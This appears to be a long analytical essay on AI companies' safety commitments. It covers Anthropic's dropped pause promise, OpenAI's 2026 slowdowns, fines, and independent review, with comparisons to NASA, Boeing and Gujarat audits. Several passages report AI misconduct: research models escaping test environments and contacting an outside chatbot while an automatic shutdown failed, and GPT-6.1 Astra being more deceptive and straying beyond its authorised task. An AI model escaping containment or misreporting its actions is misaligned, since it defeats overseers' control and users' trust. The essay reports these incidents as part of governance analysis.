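The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse. A criminal turned away by one company can go to another, so one company's pause may hardly reduce the danger even if its rivals change nothing.

The defenders also say that promises nobody can keep make people less honest. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself when a finding that a model was dangerous could have stopped the company's work. GovAI adds that Anthropic would have faced a similar temptation if it had kept the promise in its written policy and later invoked the old escape clause, which was in a footnote. It would then have had a strong incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk, whether or not that was true.

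Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic had not hidden anything. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold themselves to similar ones.

### The case against

Karnofsky conceded in the same post that it had been easy to get a different impression, of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company that can rewrite its own rules is not really bound in this way.

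Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong objected that other people had relied on the promise. An engineer may have chosen to work at Anthropic because of it, and a legislator may have thought regulation less urgent. Neither can easily make up for years of relying on the promise after the company changes its mind. GovAI is milder but also says that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The warnings Karnofsky mentions were real, but the important one was in a footnote, while the promise was in the description of the policy's purpose.

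Critics also charge that Anthropic dropped its rules as they began to constrain it. The dates support this for some of the smaller rules. Anthropic gave up its deadline for the ASL-4 tests seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model, narrowed the security standard eight days before that release, and removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had reached it.

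The charge applies less well to the promise to pause. Anthropic says it changed the promise before it had reached the higher levels, and Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Still, a promise about a distant emergency requires nothing of a company until the emergency is near. If a company keeps the promises that are easy to keep and revises the hard ones, it can comply with its policy every year without ever giving anything up.

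A pause might also have helped with the problem that Anthropic blames for the change. In GovAI's view, a leading company that stopped work would have sent a credible signal that it took the danger seriously, which might have moved others to act. A company will not get the same reaction by publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then explaining why it is going ahead anyway.

### GovAI's verdict and the delay of November 2026

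Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI assessment, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less of a loss than others did. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that keeps a commitment in writing but won't follow it.

They had reservations too. Other companies might copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It also could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

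This last point exposes a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company has explained why it could not promise to stop for years while its rivals carried on, but not why it could not promise a shorter stop, say two months, to publish its evidence and ask others to join.

Anthropic has since shown that it can manage a short pause. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would not start the initial training of its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned, so that it could protect the weights better and improve alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's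 shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors do not seem to have punished the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they think.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as voluntary and still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic chose the length of this delay and the conditions for ending it, whereas the old policy might have required it to stop for much longer, at a time it had not chosen. Amodei's supporters can reasonably say that a company doesn't need a binding promise to slow down, but six weeks of restraint is only slight evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint meant losing its place among the leaders.

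### Telling learning from erosion

The reason a company gives for changing its rules doesn't show whether the company is learning or cutting corners, because a company that was cutting corners would also give a good reason. Facts that are harder to arrange afterward are better evidence.

Timing is the easiest of these to check. Relaxing a rule just before it would have delayed a launch deserves more suspicion than relaxing it when no launch is at stake. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed the rule to avoid the delay, because people often discover a rule's flaws only when they first have to apply it. A company can avoid the suspicion by revising the rule early, or by applying the old rule to the current launch and the new one from the next launch onward.

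The direction of rule changes is easier to see over a series than in a single case. If a company's first rules were as likely to be too lax as too strict, honest corrections should tighten some and loosen others. Anthropic's changes go both ways, but not evenly. Apart from the thresholds it added in March 2025, most of the rules it has added since then concern what it must publish and who may check it, while most of those it has removed concern what it must achieve before it goes ahead.

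Who decides on a change also matters. At Anthropic, the two executives who apply the policy also propose changes to it, though the board must approve them. Outside readers prompted two of the clarifications in version 3.1, but only after version 3.0 had taken effect. Publishing a draft and inviting objections would take a company a few weeks and would show whether its reasons persuade anyone who doesn't gain from the change.

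The last test is whether the company states what the old rule would have required and how far short it would have fallen. Anthropic did this in October 2024 for its four shortfalls. It also regularly lists its revisions, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But readers can't tell from a list of changes whether the company could have met the rule it changed.

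| Change by Anthropic | Was the old rule about to bind? | Direction | Did Anthropic state the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests, October 2024 | Anthropic had just missed the deadline | Looser | Yes, three days |
| Skilled insiders excluded, May 2025 | Yes, within eight days | Looser | No |
| AI R&D-4 threshold removed, February 2026 | Yes, Anthropic could barely rule it out | Looser | Partly |
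| Promise to pause removed, February 2026 | Perhaps within two years | Looser, with new duties to report | Yes, in general terms |

By these tests, the May 2025 footnote looks worse than the removal of the promise to pause, although it was a far smaller change and attracted much less debate. Anthropic could still clear up the doubt by publishing how its security on 13 May 2025 compared with what the wording in force that day required.

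## What commitments made in advance can achieve

Anthropic could change a security footnote eight days before a launch because nothing in its policy made a late change difficult. An advance commitment is a promise about what a company will do under pressure, and it is useful only if it makes the wrong decision harder to make at that time.

### What makes a promise hold

A rule works best if people can tell when it applies without arguing. xAI's limit on lying had an exact number, but the company could dispute which models the limit covered. OpenAI could dispute whether its rule on misalignment safeguards covered a model without long-range autonomy. Each company then settled the question itself, for a model it wanted to release.

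The rule should also name the person who may waive it, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. If the company publishes its waivers, outsiders can count them and notice when every borderline case has gone the same way.

Each waiver also needs an expiry date, or the exception may become the new rule. But an expiry date is not enough if renewal is easy. Lawrence Mulloy's waivers before the Challenger accident each covered a single flight, and he issued another for the next one. Renewal should require something more, such as new test results or the agreement of someone more senior. OpenAI's escape clause about rivals requires a public notice, but it sets no date for restoring the old safeguards.

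Breaking the promise must also have consequences for the company. Amodei argues that recruitment already provides some. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that drops a popular promise should find it harder to hire. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. But less than nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not mind much, and some may have preferred a company free to keep going.

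### Putting a price on exceptions

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a paper about central banks, Susanne Lohmann worked out how hard it should be to override a rule. Governments face a form of time inconsistency, because they can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expected. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with more inflation but no extra jobs. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But that banker will do too little to protect jobs after a severe shock, such as a jump in oil prices.

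In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker, but it incurs a penalty *c* if it does. Firms and workers first agree on wages. Then the shock occurs, and the banker chooses an inflation rate. The government either accepts that rate or imposes its own and incurs *c*.

Lohmann showed that the best value of *c* lies between zero, which leaves the banker with no real power, and infinity, which means the banker never has to give way, even in a crisis. After a small shock, overruling the banker is not worth *c* to the government, so the banker can keep inflation low. After a large one, the banker gives way just enough that overruling is still not worth *c*. The country gets low inflation in ordinary times and some flexibility in a crisis, and the government never actually overrules the banker.

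A simpler calculation shows how a penalty for exceptions could work inside an AI company. The biased manager from the earlier example counts future harm at only 60% of its size. Twenty models come up for release before their tests are finished. Releasing the first early would gain 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 20, and each early release would do 15 units of harm later. Only gains above 15 justify an exception, but the manager counts the harm as 9 and will release early for any gain above that. The next step is to add an immediate personal penalty for the manager for each exception.

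| Cost to the manager of each exception | Early releases | Total gain minus total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 165 − 165 = 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 132 − 120 = 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 90 − 75 = 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Exceptions forbidden | 0 | 0 |

A cost of 6 is ideal here because it exactly cancels the manager's bias. Complete freedom and complete rigidity both produce nothing, but they tie only because of the numbers used here.

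The penalty for making an exception should be unpleasant for the person who decides but do little damage to anyone else. Requiring the manager to sign a public explanation works well because it embarrasses the manager and informs everyone else. If each exception instead cost the company 6 units of money, the five exceptions in the best case would cost 30 units to gain 15.

Lohmann's government and banker are separate people, whereas in an AI company the executives who want the launch usually have the final say. Everyone in her model can also see how big the shock is, but in an AI company it may be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. The manager can therefore claim that the rule doesn't apply instead of making an exception. Suppose defending a narrow reading of the rule carries a penalty of only 2 units for the manager. The manager will then never make an honest exception, which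 carries a penalty of 6. The manager will release nine models early, the net gain will fall from 15 to 9, and the company will have no exceptions on record. A company that raises the penalty for exceptions also has to make narrow readings harder to defend.

### METR's escape clause

In 2023 METR, which helped to develop the idea of these policies, proposed a demanding escape clause. Karnofsky quotes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could keep building more powerful models if it believed that its rivals posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe,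 and keep working with governments on limits that would bind everyone.

Few executives would sign such a statement just to meet a launch date. OpenAI's 2025 clause is much easier to use, because the company would be assuring the public that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, rather than admitting to danger as it would under METR's clause.

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original proposal, now thinks its language was too strong. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but has no convincing evidence that it is high, so it could not honestly announce an immediate danger of catastrophe. Anthropic had been in that position for more than nine months when he wrote. He also expects that if a company did invoke the clause, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would learn that they could scrap their commitments whenever it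 suited them.

The first objection is a good reason to change the declaration, but not to drop it. A company in the grey zone could truthfully state that it can no longer show a model to be safe and is going ahead anyway, which would still be embarrassing to sign. The second objection is a guess about public opinion. It may be right, but even a statement that the public ignores could matter to employees, regulators or a court.

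### What softer promises have done

Karnofsky thinks a promise can change a company's behaviour without a threat to stop work. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection for certain dangerous subjects without something very like its policy.

Building a good classifier was only part of that work. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers and keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints when it blocked harmless requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure partner companies selling access to Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the policy helped because everyone knew Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported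 it.

He also describes a subtler effect, which followed a 2025 report in which Anthropic explained why it believed its new safeguards met its standard. Since then, when staff have considered changing the classifiers or exempting a customer, someone has often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". This resembles the manager example, because staff can still make the change but must justify it in public.

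However, Anthropic built these protections under its old policy, when missing the standard could still have delayed a model. Karnofsky credits the public goal rather than the threat of delay, but both were present, so the episode can't show which one led Anthropic to build the protections. He also doesn't say how often staff went ahead with a change after someone brought up having to explain it, and he is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth all the effort.

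Karnofsky draws a narrower lesson, which is that goals should be ambitious but achievable. He argues that a runner goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record. The later security standards looked impossible to meet in time, so staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope. Even an achievable goal can misdirect effort. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on stopping thieves from copying its model weights led it to neglect more ordinary security.

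Under the 2026 policy, missing a safety goal no longer stops a launch. Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be incentive enough, though he calls this an open question. In October, Anthropic met its jailbreak goal almost three months early, which supports his view. But these incentives work best when a goal is compatible with the company's business, since an employee could get a worse review for delaying the year's most important model than for missing a security target.

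### When companies held back in 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had written in 2024, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Both predictions were seriously tested for the first time within months.

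| What the company held back | How long | What set it off | Terms for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: part of its work on Astra, August | 27 days until release | A rule in its framework, soon after an incident | New security controls for each piece of work |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and early results from Astra | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
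| OpenAI: training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, September | 11 days | Another escape | Proven fixes and more attempts to break them |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancelled | Its own release standards | None, as OpenAI moved on to later models |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next models, November | At least six weeks | Its own discretion | Satisfactory progress on safety by January |
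| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, November | No fixed period | Its own discretion | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic: use of a new model to improve later ones, November | 14 days per model, as a trial | Its own discretion | The end of the 14 days |

OpenAI's slowed release of Astra is the clearest example of a rule taking effect. The company concluded one evening that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced the slowdown the next day. Its framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because OpenAI had already decided what such a finding would mean, it did not have to debate the question from scratch while a valuable model awaited release.

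But OpenAI had reasons to slow down besides the rule. Earlier that week, before the finding, Michael Dalton of OpenAI had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have applied the rule as promptly in a month with fewer incidents.

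OpenAI also paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, although the framework requires it to halt development until it has worked out what protection would be adequate. The company could argue that it had worked this out, since it announced the controls the same day. It then moved the paused work into more secure environments piece by piece, starting with safety research, and reported "great cost and delays".

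Karnofsky's prediction holds only because he wrote "by a significant amount". OpenAI kept its place among the leaders after a slowdown of less than four weeks, but the rule still had a real effect on a model the company badly wanted to release. By Karnofsky's standard, the rule was a good one because OpenAI could meet its requirements within weeks.

The pause in September followed an accident on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

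If this was one of OpenAI's most serious alerts, the run continued for about five times the 30 minutes that its August rule allowed. The staff may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. Either way, the promise depended on equipment that nobody had tested well enough.

A company's promise to stop is much more believable once the company has shown that it can. OpenAI accepted a larger loss this time by abandoning the model's training run and planning a new one with better alignment. Work on its other models resumed on 1 October. In November OpenAI said that its frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

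During that pause, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed the company's own safety and alignment standards and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users accurately what it had done.

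This decision falls between a rule and discretion. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for honesty, but after the sycophantic update of April 2025 the company had promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. It kept that promise shortly before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Comparison with an earlier model helped to reveal a decline in this case, although such comparisons can hide a decline that is gradual.

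Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes several experts on OpenAI's decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the halt, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the halt but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

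Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably did OpenAI little harm, because customers could already use the first Astra. They also waited about two months at most for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was among the strongest public models by early December. OpenAI had set no public conditions for that successor at the time of the cancellation. The cancellation was a safety measure only to the extent that GPT-6.2 corrected the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, and a published pass mark would have let outsiders check whether it did.

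### Six weeks at Anthropic

In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, yet in November it announced the longest of these delays. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had caused the delay. He also said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

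Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so better methods are ready when training begins.

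The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies again with every model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

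The 14-day wait has one feature of a good commitment, because anyone can check whether 14 days have passed. It is less clear when the count must start, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Anthropic has also called the wait an experiment, which leaves the company free to end it.

Anthropic has made sacrifices for the delay, whatever effect it has on when dangerous AI arrives. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Its shares nevertheless closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which should make it easier to show restraint again.

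In all seven cases, the company either decided for itself when it could go ahead or had written the terms that determined this. OpenAI acted fastest when a written rule and a recent accident both supported the same action. No company had to wait so long that a rival was likely to overtake it permanently.

### Fines for broken promises

The law can raise the penalty for breaking a promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

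New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its Code of Practice places similar duties on companies that sign it, and the AI Act behind the code is binding whether or not they sign. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, from that month, the European Commission could restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

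Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue early in 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. The maximum European fine, 3% of annual revenue, would then be about $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. Few violations would attract the full European fine, but a possible loss of that size can influence a launch decision. A $1 million fine is too small to do that, though the lawsuit and the bad publicity might.

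Even a large fine has limited effect if the company can change the promise it would be fined for breaking. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 would have been legal under that rule, and Anthropic could have published the explanation three weeks after the launch. Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening a commitment among the main gaps in current laws. A simple improvement would be to require notice before a change, so that a company could not loosen a rule for a model it was about to release.

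### Anthropic's second framework

Companies can also promise less in the document that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the new document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore holds Anthropic only to vague promises, and its detailed ones remain voluntary. She adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

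Gallagher writes about the work of a campaigning group, and what Anthropic did can reasonably be defended. A company that faces fines for breaking a promise has good reason to promise only what it is sure it can do. If Anthropic had made its whole policy legally binding, it might have removed the ambitious parts. Other companies do something similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the Californian and European laws, separately from the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework also covers some models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

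Still, the arrangement attaches the penalty to the wrong document. If only the less detailed document is enforceable in court, a complaint like the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex becomes harder to bring, because the company can say that the detailed rule was never a legal duty.

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the minimum standards. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting rules for public companies under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, and sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers should not write the technical details, but an expert board could revise them far more often than a legislature could.

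Karnofsky observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than something nobody has tried. By that logic, the 14-day wait could make a legally required one more likely, even if it achieves little by itself. By the same logic, companies that drop a practice weaken the case for making it compulsory.

Amodei now wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic would then face a binding requirement to stop, like the one it gave up in February, but its American rivals would face it too. Lifland supports this power but warns that officials would have to make disputed judgements because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

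### Limits that rivals would share

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past each one. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, while under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

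A shared limit would remove the usual reason for an escape clause, because no company could point to a less careful rival among the members. It would not help with companies that refused to join. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as part of the measure. This is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower score. In general,

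perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The attraction is that the result is a single number, which leaves much less to argue about than a phrase like "notably more capable".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

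The problem Kaplan identifies is general. The clearer a trigger is, the easier it may be to satisfy without reducing the risk. OpenAI's suggestion to use perplexity alongside other tests would help, but it would bring back some of the judgement that a single number avoids. Lifland's group would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than a model's abilities, but a company that found more efficient methods would make more progress with the same amount.

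Competitors who agree to slow down may also violate antitrust law. TechSpot reported that Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which Altman supported, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit within weeks. Governments could remove that obstacle by setting the limits themselves or by legally permitting the companies to agree on them. The companies would still have to agree on a numerical limit and on who may declare that one of them has exceeded it.

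## What independent review can achieve

Someone has to judge whether a company has broken its own rules or exceeded a limit it shares with other companies. In most of the disputes described so far, the company that wanted the release made that judgment itself. Independent review gives the job to people who do not answer to those who gain from the release.

Many arrangements are called independent review. They can differ in who picks and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, when the review happens, and whether it can stop a release. Doing well on one of these points doesn't make up for doing badly on another. For example, a reviewer who can stop a launch is of little use if the launch team decides what the reviewer sees.

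### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the reform, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

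In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to a random sample of the plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (the soot and dust in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from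 the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonus. It also concerned a quantity that a second engineer can remeasure, while whether an AI model would help a determined attacker is harder to check. But the incentive was the same as in AI, since an auditor who displeased a plant could lose that plant's business.

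More inspections are not enough by themselves. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate for some Gujarat plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. When inspectors chose where to go, they found more of the extreme violators, which suggests that reviewers should be free to decide what to examine.

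### Who may waive a rule at NASA

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted NASA to create an engineering authority with sole power to waive technical requirements. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times. Under the board's plan, he would have needed the authority's approval each time.

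This plan gives good answers to all four questions, but NASA kept the final decision on launches with its administrator. In June 2006, before the second flight after Columbia, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because they worried that foam could come off another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men accepted this and did not appeal, and the flight went well.

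One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, for the same reason that earlier safe flights proved little about the seals. Still, the process was much better than on the night before Challenger, because the objection reached the person in charge, who had to overrule it openly and explain why.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees check designs on the government's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. They know the aircraft well and can find faults early in development. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft.

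Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that some FAA engineers had learned of the higher limit only after the first crash.

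The FAA had the power to stop the Boeing 737 MAX, but some of its staff were judging an outdated description. The review also concentrated on how the MAX differed from earlier 737s, because Boeing had applied to certify it as a change to a design the FAA first approved in 1967. An AI company that tests an update only against its last model has to watch for the same problem of a change growing after its review.

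A congressional investigation published in 2020 described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did the FAA's work and answered the survey, 39% reported potential "undue pressure". This shows that reviewers can face pressure when their careers depend on the company under review, though it doesn't show that pressure caused the fault in MCAS.

There are serious arguments for delegation. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines also had a very good safety record under the system. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act for it, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

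### Reviewers inside the AI companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews models before release, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

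OpenAI has since cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's own standards, but the cancellation doesn't show whether the committee forced the decision or was only told about it.

A board is also limited by what it knows. In 2024, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, explained why the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A committee that blocked a very valuable model might face similar resistance.

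At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold back a model, but both are senior executives of the company that would profit from it. Ordinary staff are the most likely to notice a problem early. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking informally is useful when a rule is unclear, because an engineer can raise a doubt without accusing anyone. But employees can only report a concern through these channels, and someone else has to act on it.

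Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would have no financial stake in the company and would, over time, elect most of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for the outside reviewers it selects and brief the trust regularly. Anthropic therefore has less control over who reviews it than a plant had under the old Gujarat system, where the plant chose its auditor alone, but the company still proposes the candidates.

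None of the April powers lets the trust stop a release directly. It can refuse to approve some Risk Reports, and it can influence the board through the directors it elects. No board, trust or safety committee at either company is publicly known to have stopped a release that the executives wanted. Executives may have dropped plans they expected these bodies to reject, which outsiders would not see, but outsiders have no evidence yet that any of these bodies would block a release.

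### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviews AI companies' claims about risk and tests their models. It is funded by donations and does not charge the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

METR's reviews have found faults. In a Risk Report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. Some of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR criticised the sample size and the way the company had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

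METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because more evidence had appeared since the launch. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The lack of such reports is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but METR could use it as evidence only because the model had been in use for months. A review that depends on such evidence can't protect anyone before a release. METR did expect Anthropic to revise its report in response.

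METR's working conditions changed from one review to the next. In September METR (2026) summarised its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster the company was improving its models.

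| METR's work in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could edit the summary, though METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
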